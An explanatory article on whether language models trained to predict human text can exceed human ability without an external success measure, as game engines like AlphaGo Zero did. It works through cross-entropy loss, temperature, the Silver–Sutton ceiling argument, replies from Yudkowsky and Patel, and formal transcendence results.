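# Can language models trained to imitate human text surpass it without an external measure of success, as game engines did?

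## Two training signals: matching human text and winning a game

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one mainly by training it to predict, one small piece at a time, an enormous body of writing, most of which people wrote. Game engines, the programs that play chess or Go, can learn from the results of games instead. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and passed human level within days. The winner of a game of Go does not depend on what anyone thinks of the moves, so its training had a target independent of human skill, whereas a model that predicts text has only the text to learn from.

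Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide to language models for scientists, holds that a model can reproduce only the kinds of pattern in its training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, stress that the training text comes from a crowd, and that a model of a crowd can often outperform every person in it. Both could be right, since a model might combine familiar patterns and still outperform each of the people it learned them from.

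### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. Repeating this over a whole corpus is called next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position. Developers can therefore train on huge amounts of text. Barolo gives the example of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, about 85 percent of them from an archive of the web. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for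 its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten trillion tokens of text.

Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. A model needs some arithmetic to continue "The square root of 4 is", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, and other sentences require facts about novelists or flowers. The training target also doesn't describe how a model arrives at its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares confusing the two to thinking that people doing arithmetic must have reproduction in mind because evolution selected for it.

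Training minimises a score called the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average over all positions. With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

Suppose now that the training text contains the same chess position 100 times, each time with a different player to move. Sixty of them play move A and forty play move B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 has this average loss:

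−0.6 × ln(0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673

No other pair of probabilities gives as low a loss. If the model gives A a probability of q, the slope of the loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6. The formula has no term for which move wins. If B forces checkmate and A loses, a model that puts 0.99 on B favors the winning move, but its loss is 2.77, about four times the minimum.

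*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average of its contributors' probabilities. In practice, the model averages over contributors it cannot tell apart. If the earlier moves of a game show that the player is a master, and masters prefer B, the best prediction shifts towards B. The loss rewards a model for working out who is writing and how good they are, but only because this helps it match them more closely.

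The 0.673 is also a floor. It comes from the players' disagreement with one another, and no amount of chess knowledge gets below it.

A trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 1, the program picks each token with the probability the model gave it, so on average A comes up 60 times in 100 and B 40. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The split between A and B becomes 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and 98 to 2 at 0.1. At zero, the program always picks A.

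Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players, which helps only when the majority is right. If A wins, the model at temperature zero always plays it, while a player picked at random from the hundred plays it 60 percent of the time. If B wins, the model never plays it, while the random player still does 40 percent of the time.

### Learning from the result

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In the same chess position, an engine trained this way might try A and lose, for a reward of 0, then try B and win, for a reward of 1. The probability of B then goes up, and the training doesn't limit it to 0.4.

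The difference is greater for a move C that none of the hundred players chose. A model trained only on those hundred games minimizes its loss by giving C zero probability, whether C is a blunder or the best move. A network that has seen similar positions may still give C some probability, which is one reason real cases are harder to predict than this example. An engine trained on game results will learn how good C is if it sometimes plays it.

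In self-play, an engine's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself, so the opponent gets stronger as the engine does. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the cycle in *AlphaGo Zero*. The network starts out playing at random. It plays games against itself with the help of a search program that looks ahead through possible moves, and training then updates it to predict the moves and the eventual winner. The updated network plays the next round of games. The cycle uses no human games. The same method later worked for chess and shogi, and in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) the program started with no knowledge of each game except its rules.

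Winning has drawbacks as a training signal. A game gives one result for dozens of moves and doesn't show which moves caused it, whereas text supplies a target at every token. The skill learned is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned shogi this way cannot play Go well. Text covers subjects as different as law, cookery and chess, but no one has a rule for judging a paragraph the way a game's rules determine the winner.

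### What makes a measure external

Language models are trained with an objective score, cross-entropy loss. Anyone who runs the same model on the same text will get the same loss, which measures how closely the model's predictions match that text.

How well a model predicts text correlates strongly with its ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, reports the loss of the company's models on a fixed body of its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a newer model began to produce major results in mathematics. But the post acknowledges that the loss does not directly correspond to any task people care about. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its abilities rise sharply and the loss does not fall at all. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. OpenAI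 does not expect it to be zero, and cannot say how much of real text is as unpredictable as the choice between A and B.

An external objective metric, by contrast, measures success at a task, such as winning a game, where the result depends on the rules or the world and not on anyone's opinion. A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, such as a proof checker, an answer key, or a set of tests that a computer program must pass. It can be mathematically simple. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), the reward is a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 0 or 1. Verifiers have faults too, since a broken program can pass a thin set of tests, but these differ from the faults of a person who rates an answer by how good it looks.

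The choice of signal is separate from the choice of training method, though people often confuse the two. That 2025 paper studies several algorithms, including Self-Taught Reasoner. In this algorithm, a model generates answers, the program discards every answer with a reward of 0, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. This cycle repeats for several rounds. The training method is always imitation, and all the information about success comes from the filtering step.

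*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) does the reverse. A model reasons for a while, then predicts how a passage continues, and earns a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches what comes next. This is formally reinforcement learning, but the reward still measures agreement with text, so if the passage contains a mistake, the model is rewarded for predicting the mistake. Whether a model had an external measure of success therefore depends on what earned the reward, not on whether the training is called reinforcement learning.

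### Base models and deployed assistants

A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. Hardly anyone outside the field uses one, because the assistants the public knows have had much more training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions with suitable responses, again with cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, usually ones where a person has marked the better of the two, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that people preferred. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier, mainly for mathematics and code.

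Companies give few details of the mixture. The system card for Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, so even the text that such models learn from is no longer purely human. It also mentions "rigorous post-training" and paid workers who choose between responses.

If a deployed assistant does something that no person has done, the cause might be text prediction, the human ratings, the checked rewards, or some combination. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length. OpenAI's own post describes the later stages as ways to draw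 out abilities that the base model already has. It is hard to tell from outside which reading is right, because a skill that appears only after reinforcement learning may be new or may have been present before at a low probability. Base models provide clearer evidence about imitation, as do small models trained only on human records, such as the chess players' games that Zhang and colleagues used.

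### Three meanings of "beyond the training data"

The weakest claim is that a model is *better than the average contributor*. In the chess position, the model at temperature zero meets this standard if A is the winning move. This is a modest achievement, because the sixty players who chose A also got the position right.

A model is *better than the best contributor* if it scores higher than every person whose work it learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence, and define it as achieving a higher expected reward on a test than any contributor does. A test of one chess position cannot show transcendence if a contributor already picked the winning move, but a test of a hundred positions can. Suppose a hundred players each get forty positions wrong, with the errors spread so that sixty players get each position right. The majority vote then scores 100, while each player scores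 60. If all the players make the same mistakes on the same forty positions, the majority vote also scores 60.

Whether a model surpasses the people it imitates depends heavily on the test. Abreu and colleagues mention a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. It might beat every person whose writing it was trained on in an exam covering all three subjects, and still lose to a cryptographer on the cryptography questions. Surpassing the best human can mean having wider knowledge or being more skilled at one thing, and the second is much harder to achieve.

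Playing strength in games is usually measured by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings predict a score of 0.5, a 200-point lead about 0.76, and a 400-point lead about 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of players who play each other, so a rating of 1500 on a chess website is not the same strength as 1500 in a national federation. Zhang and colleagues used Glicko-2, a related system that adds a margin of uncertainty to each rating, because the website that supplied their games uses it.

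The most demanding claim is that a model has knowledge or methods that no contributor had. The majority voter in the hundred positions beats everyone by making fewer mistakes, but it does not meet this standard because some human player chose every move it makes. Abreu and colleagues describe a closer case, in which a model combines facts known to two different contributors to answer a question that neither could have answered. The answer is new, although the facts behind it were already in the text. Methods that nobody had written down even in pieces go further, such as the unconventional strategies that Silver and Hassabis report from AlphaGo Zero. Self-play can find such methods because they win games, whereas training a model only to predict text does not reward them until someone has written them down.

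## The argument that imitation has a ceiling, and the replies

Training on text does not reward methods that no one has written down, so some researchers conclude that imitation has a ceiling at about the level of human knowledge. DeepMind's researchers wrote in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, has since made a much broader case with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

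### The argument in steps

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from April 2025, accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities. They think that on its own it probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model only for agreeing with what people wrote.
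2. People write down only what they already know or believe, mistakes included.
3. A model that learns only to agree with people therefore cannot separate their mistakes from their truths, or recognize a good idea that none of them has had.
4. Human ratings do not remove this limit, because raters mark down good ideas that they fail to appreciate.
5. To go far beyond human knowledge, a system needs rewards that come from the results of its own actions.

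Silver and Sutton illustrate this with the history of science. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. Without testing its ideas this way, they argue, an AI becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

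In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept some rewards that involve a person. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was good, Silver and Sutton call the reward grounded, because the report measures a result. If an expert only reads the recipe and scores it, they call the score a prejudgement, because the expert has not seen the result.

The usual example of a good idea that experts failed to appreciate is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, points out that human raters might have given it a thumbs-down. The example is good evidence that ratings impose a ceiling but weaker evidence that imitation does, since AlphaGo began by learning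 from human games and still found the move. Ratings may also be less limiting than the example suggests. People can often check a proof they could never have found, so the ceiling set by their ratings can be well above their own ability. Silver and Sutton write only that prejudgement "usually" imposes a ceiling.

Silver and Sutton also say that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data sources that could improve a strong model, and that progress from such data alone is slowing. This claim about supply is separate from the ceiling argument, because a shortage of text would slow a text predictor even if text could in principle teach it anything. The slowdown is also hard to see from 2026. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the skeptics, found little hard evidence that making language models bigger will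 stop working soon.

### No goal and no ground truth

Sutton put the case more strongly in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen, and that language models have no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs about what to do. A language model in conversation gets no such signal, and Sutton concluded that there is no right thing for it to say and no ground truth.

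Patel answered that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a real one, because predicting tokens does nothing to influence them. He is right that the model's predictions don't change the text. But "no ground truth" is too strong, because training has a right answer at every position, the token that came next. Training doesn't separately check whether the text is true or the chess move is good.

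Patel then brought up the language models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought the physical world was different. This exception is large, because developers can set a similar goal wherever a program can check the answer. A language model trained on checked answers is no longer the pure imitator that Sutton was criticizing.

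By 2026 Sutton was making the exception himself. In a speech covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says ordinary generative models produce plenty of variations but do not evaluate them, so good new ideas are lost. He credits several systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

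Two of these don't fit well with a general argument against imitation. Claude Code runs on a language model that began by predicting text. AlphaFold learned mainly from examples, much as a text predictor does, but its examples were protein structures measured in laboratories, so the right answers came from nature rather than from anyone's opinion. This suggests that a model's limits depend less on whether it imitates than on the source of what it imitates.

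### Two companies

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a research company, Oak Lab (Nichols, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, July 2026). Their main complaint in Sequoia's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) is that a language model stops learning when people start using it. Javed accepts any amount of training on text beforehand. Sutton says that prior knowledge is fine in principle, but that in practice researchers who are fond of it tend to neglect learning. He calls language models both a success and a warning, because they improved enormously with more computation but he expects the internet's finite size to eventually limit them.

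The objection that models stop learning after training is separate from the argument that imitation has a ceiling. A model could surpass every person by the end of its training and learn nothing afterwards, and another could learn every day without ever matching a good chemist.

Sutton and Javed also reject the idea that developers can get around the limits of human text by generating artificial data. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Developers would first have to work out what data would teach this skill, so their expertise would limit what the drone could learn. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need its developers to understand echolocation.

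Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that the company's planned "superlearner" will have no pre-training and is meant to discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. They work for Sequoia, one of the firms that led the investment, so this is an investor's account of a plan, not a result. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

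The five steps imply that a system needs rewards from results at some point, but it could still learn from human text first. Silver and Sutton's leading example, DeepMind's mathematical proof program AlphaProof, worked this way. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

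The ceiling argument assumes that text contains only what its writers knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, attacked this assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), two years before Silver and Sutton's essay. He argues that the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet does not stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of it. GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, but the argument applies to any text predictor.

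Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them and writes "3233, 53, 61". A model that processes text from left to right receives 3233 first and has to factor it to predict 53, which is a little harder than multiplying. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer's computer can still multiply them in an instant, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty.

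Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist copies a measurement into the results section of a paper, but a model that has read only the methods section has to predict it. A reporter writes down what happened yesterday, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation per token. And predicting exactly which mistake someone will make can take more understanding than making it.

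These examples refute the claim that people write down only what they already know or believe. People also write down what they observe, and in those passages the world determines the next token. It is still true that no text contains a proof nobody has found or the result of an experiment nobody has run. But a model might work out such a proof or result by generalizing. If it learned to predict recorded boiling points from the structure of molecules, it could estimate the boiling point of a compound that no one has made.

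### From a hard task to an able model

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter accepts his answer but disputes much of the rest. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that GPT's training task is harder than being a human. The commenter objects that nobody can rank the two this way. Human brains also predict things, such as the signals that will arrive from the eyes, and doing that perfectly would be a task of unlimited difficulty too, yet human intelligence is limited. The commenter argues that what a system learns depends on its design and resources, and that a system with limited resources will not use them on predictions that bring too little benefit. For example, it may be worth modeling a person's habitual errors, but probably not their random slips.

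Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something narrower. He was claiming that human-level ability is not enough to do GPT's task perfectly, so the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. His critic agreed, but they still disagreed about whether we can learn anything useful about the models trained on the task from its difficulty.

A model could have an excellent average loss without being able to find the prime factors of a number. Suppose that each digit of the factors is one token, and that a model with no idea how to factor gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. Its loss on those digits is then ln(10), or about 2.30, per digit. If such digits make up one token in a million, learning to factor perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.0000023. Almost anything else the model could learn would lower it more. Training may also fail to teach factoring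 because it works by small improvements, and there may be no half-learned version of factoring that would lower the loss.

Measurements in scientific papers are a more favorable case than lists of large primes, because they are much more common and a rough understanding of chemistry already makes some results more predictable than others. How far training gets beyond human ability therefore probably varies by subject, and a general argument about the difficulty of prediction can't replace measuring it.

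### Predicting well and producing good work

Even a superhuman predictor might not do superhuman work when asked. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can predict a person's mistakes. When she plays that person, she makes the same mistakes, though she may be far more capable. The comparison supports his claim about what a predictor could know, but it also shows why that knowledge is hard to use. For example, if a chess model recognizes from the opening moves that a player is weak, its best prediction is a weak move.

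A prompt can shift the model's predictions towards what champions play by presenting the coming moves as a champion's. But the corpus contains no games by a player better than all the players in it, so a prompt asking for such play works only if the model can extrapolate from strong play to stronger play.

A commenter on the same post gives a case where training for prediction makes the output worse. A hash function turns any phrase into a fixed-length string of characters that looks random. Computing this string, called the hash, is easy, but recovering the phrase from it is practically impossible. In the commenter's example, a corpus contains many pairs, each with the hash first and the phrase second. To write a convincing new pair, a program would choose a phrase, compute its hash, and print the hash before the phrase.

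Next-token prediction discourages the model from choosing a phrase first and then printing its hash, even though this strategy is easy to compute and would produce good work. In training, the model has to predict the hash before it sees the phrase that the writer chose. If it chose its own phrase and predicted that phrase's hash, it would nearly always be wrong and have a high loss. If the hash uses sixteen different characters, the model does best to give each a probability of about 1/16. When it generates text, it therefore prints a random string followed by an unrelated phrase.

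Real writing is rarely this contrived, and a model that can write out its plans before it answers could choose the phrase first. The example still shows that a model's loss can fall without its work getting better.

### Imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes

Patel returned to the subject in October 2025 in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, which argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. An episode in reinforcement learning is one complete attempt, such as a game of Go. Patel describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, where the model guesses the next token and earns a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

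The chess position in which sixty players choose move A and forty choose move B is a convenient test of this. Suppose that the model earns 1 for guessing the move that a player made and 0 otherwise. If it guesses A with probability p, its expected reward is:

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so the model learns to guess A every time, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest when p is 0.6. But if the reward for a correct guess is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so that unlikely correct guesses get a larger reward, the average update to the model is identical to the one from cross-entropy loss. Patel's comparison therefore holds with this reward.

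Both rewards measure how closely the model agrees with the writer, and neither depends on who wins the game. They therefore measure the model's accuracy only where the writer was accurate.

The episode also ends before the guess can have any consequences. If the model guesses a third move, C, the training text still continues with A or B, so the model is never trained on the game that C would have led to. This objection underlies Sutton's remark about tokens, and calling imitation a form of reinforcement learning does not answer it.

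Patel concedes that the true token is not ground truth in Sutton's sense. His better argument is that imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. A model that starts from nothing would almost never produce a correct olympiad proof, so it would almost never earn a reward. A model that has read human mathematics gets some proofs right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Patel borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared human text to fossil fuel. Fossil fuel will run out, but an industrial civilization could hardly have developed solar panels without it. Patel also points out that AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which did not, both became superhuman, though AlphaZero was stronger.

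This is a serious objection to Silver's plan to do without human data. But it does not refute the claim that imitation alone has a ceiling, because Patel attributes the model's further progress to the checked proofs.

### What would tell the two sides apart

Much of the most impressive evidence fits both positions. If a language model proves a new theorem after training with a proof checker, Yudkowsky's supporters can credit what it learned from text and Sutton the checker. If Ineffable's superlearner succeeds, it will show that an AI can succeed without learning from human text, but not that learning from human text limits what an AI can achieve.

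Tests of models that have had no reward-based training are more informative. Researchers can train a model only on games by players up to a known strength and see whether it beats the best of them. If the ceiling argument is right, it won't, or it will win only by making fewer slips. If it also wins with good moves that no player in the data would have chosen, that is evidence against the argument.

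Another test is to have a text predictor forecast the results of experiments that nobody had run when its training data ended, and compare its accuracy with that of specialists in the field. If the predictor is more accurate, it has learned something from the text that the specialists had not. Researchers could then ask the same model to design experiments. If its forecasts were superhuman but its designs were ordinary, that would mean the model had knowledge that imitation was failing to bring out.

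Comparing a model before and after reward-based training would show what the reward adds. If the trained model reliably solves a problem that the base model solved only a few times in 10,000 attempts, the reward has made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model never solved it, the ability is more likely to be new.

The most ambitious proposals would test whether a model trained only on earlier text could produce a scientific revolution. Patel's summary of Sutton's position includes the claim that a language model trained on text from 1900 could not have come up with relativity, and a similar proposal stops the text in 1911. Success would seriously weaken the ceiling argument, but failure would be harder to interpret. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who wrote "LLMs can't jump" (covered in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*),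 points out that Einstein had almost no failed predictions to learn from when he developed general relativity. Newton's physics fitted the measurements extremely well, and astronomers had explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by supposing a hidden planet. A system that learned from its own experiments might have accepted the planet too, so a text model's failure would not show that imitation was to blame.

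## What the mathematics says about learners that only imitate

Zhang and colleagues proved that imitation has a ceiling in one simple setting. This was a step toward their main result, that a small change in how a model picks its outputs can raise it above the ceiling. Several later results come from dropping one of the setting's assumptions.

### The average of the experts

There are k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i produces the output y, such as a move, with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each training input, chance picks one of the experts, each with probability 1/k, and that expert supplies the output. The training data therefore follow the average distribution:

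f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

A reward r(x, y) scores every output, for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The learner never sees the reward. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a test, and the trained model f̂ transcends its experts if

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum runs over all k experts. The setting is generous to the learner, which has unlimited data and can represent any function. It also assumes that all the experts face the same inputs, and that any input on the test could have turned up in training.

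Under these assumptions, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when f̂ equals f̄. Reward is linear in the probabilities, so the reward of an average is the average of the rewards:

R(f̂) = R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ max R(fᵢ)

Proposition 1 shows that a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 cannot outperform its best expert, because it scores exactly the average of its experts, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. It therefore fails even the weakest of the three standards, which is to be better than the average contributor. More data or a bigger model wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and model capacity.

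The result agrees with the usual view among researchers who train machines by demonstration. In their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. They also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an expert's aims from the expert's behavior and then trains directly for those aims. The program can end up better than the expert, since a clumsy driver may have sensible aims, but its last step is no longer imitation. Zhang and colleagues mention another route, Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences of actions and a score for each sequence. Users can ask it for a better performance than any in the data, and can sometimes get one. The scores provide an external measure of success, which most text lacks.

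### Why a lower temperature can help

Proposition 2 covers temperatures below 1. It states that if the model beats the best expert at temperature zero, it also does so at every temperature from zero up to some positive value, and that the reverse holds. This follows because the model's reward approaches the reward of always picking the most probable output as the temperature falls to zero. If that limit is strictly above the best expert's score, the model's reward must also exceed that score at temperatures close enough to zero. Whether the model beats the best expert at low temperatures therefore depends on how often the experts' most popular output is also the best one.

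Suppose that a chess position has seven legal moves and that each expert finds the best one with probability 0.4. The mistakes might be spread evenly over the other six moves, at 0.1 each. Or they might all fall on one tempting move, which then has a probability of 0.6. The model's chance of playing the best move is:

| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | All mistakes on one move |
|---|---|---|
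| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts are equally good in both cases, but at temperature zero the model is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. The training data does not show which case applies.

A real test includes some positions where the experts' most popular move is the best one and some where it isn't. If every expert scores 40 percent, a model at temperature zero, which always plays the most popular move, outscores them all when that move is best in more than 40 percent of positions. It can therefore outscore every expert it learned from even if it chooses the wrong move in most positions.

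Propositions 3 and 4 describe experts whose mistakes are harmless in this way. In Proposition 3, a single expert picks a move completely at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. The first column of the table shows this expert with ρ = 0.7. The random choices give each of the seven moves a probability of 0.1, and the best move gets another 0.3. A low temperature removes the noise, so the model outperforms its only teacher. The assumption that mistakes are pure noise is weak, since human mistakes in chess often have a reason behind them.

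In Proposition 4, each of k specialists is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and seven moves, the nine who are guessing give each move a probability of about 0.129, and the one who knows adds 0.1 to the best move. The model at temperature zero is therefore always right, whereas each specialist is right on about 23 percent of a test that covers the ten areas equally. The test has to include at least two areas, because a specialist tested only on their own area would already be perfect. The result also fails if just two of the nine always choose the same wrong move, because that move then has a probability of 0.3 and the best move only 0.2.

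These proofs use a different temperature formula from language models. Zhang and colleagues make each output's new probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is its old probability and τ is the temperature. The usual formula makes it proportional to q^(1/τ), which is equivalent to dividing the model's raw scores, called logits, by τ. At τ = 1, the first formula turns a 60–40 split into about 55–45, while the second leaves it unchanged. But at temperature zero, both formulas give the most probable output, and the proofs of Propositions 2 to 4 rely only on this.

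All four propositions concern the middle standard, being better than the best contributor. They do not support the idea that a model can have knowledge or methods no contributor had. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the effect as "just denoising of errors".

### Specialists and unseen questions

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. In real text, lawyers write much of the material about law. Abreu and colleagues therefore replace 1/k with g(i|x), the probability that expert i is the source when the input is x. They call Zhang and colleagues' effect skill denoising, and add two more ways for an imitator to transcend its experts. In skill selection, the experts write about different things, and the model benefits because people write more about what they know. In skill generalization, the model is tested on inputs that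 no expert wrote about.

Their Theorem 2.1 covers selection with two experts, a and b. Write r(a, x) for the expected reward of expert a on input x. If the model matches the mixture of the two experts and transcends them both, then this inequality must hold on average over the test:

E{ [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] } > 0

For the model to beat both experts, the expert who does better on a question must also tend to write more about it. The proof compares the model with each expert in turn. The model beats a only if the average of g(b|x) × [r(b, x) − r(a, x)] is positive. It beats b only if the average of g(a|x) × [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] is positive. Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

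For example, suppose that a cryptographer answers 90 percent of cryptography questions correctly and 10 percent of law questions, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of each, both score 50 percent. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own subject, the model's score on either subject is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. The model outscores both experts at temperature 1, which Proposition 1 would have ruled out. If each expert wrote half of the text on both subjects, the model would score 50 percent.

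The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If expert a is right 90 percent of the time on everything, b is right 50 percent of the time, and a writes 80 percent of the text, the inequality holds, but the model scores 82 percent, worse than a. On any single question, the model's reward is a weighted average of the experts' rewards. Without a lower temperature, a model that relies on selection can therefore beat the cryptographer on the whole exam, but never on the cryptography questions.

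Generalization is harder to analyze mathematically. The loss depends only on inputs that occur in training, so two models that both minimize it can answer a new question differently. A model's answer to such a question depends on what kind of solution its training tends to find.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a preference for simple solutions would be enough. Their example is a two-step question, such as the capital of the country where someone was born. With 1,000 people and places and 20 kinds of relation between them, a complete table of one-step facts has 20,000 entries, and a table of two-step facts has 400,000. A model that stores the smaller table and looks things up twice can combine a fact that only one expert knew with a fact that only another knew. This meets the most demanding of the three standards in its milder form, where the answer is new but the facts behind it are not.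 However, the argument describes what a learner with this preference would do and doesn't guarantee that any particular model will do it.

A problem of generalization can also become one of selection. If a model writes down the country before it answers, each remaining step is a question that some expert could have answered. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework, so their theory does not cover methods that nobody knew even in part.

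### Learning more than the source contains

The results so far assume the learner can represent its data perfectly. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study learners with limited computing power and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with the familiar argument that no model can predict data better than the process that generated it, so a model trained on the data seems to have nothing to learn beyond what that process contained.

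Their counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Running the rules produces objects that move across the grid and interact in predictable ways, although objects aren't part of the rules. A predictor with unlimited computing power could apply the rules step by step. A predictor with less power has to take shortcuts, and it predicts better if it learns what kinds of object there are and how they behave. It then contains structure that the program generating the data never used.

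Finzi and colleagues call the amount of such structure epiplexity. Formally, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed computing budget, where the description includes the model itself. A rough measure is the area between the model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Random strings score close to zero because the loss barely falls. Very repetitive text also scores low, because the loss falls almost at once and then stays flat.

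Their measure helps explain a puzzle about AlphaZero, whose game rules and training algorithm fit in a short program. Classical information theory ignores the effort of computing information, so it implies that the trained network contains hardly any more information than that program. Yet the network is large and plays better than any person. The puzzle is resolved if learners with limited computing power can gain information by computing.

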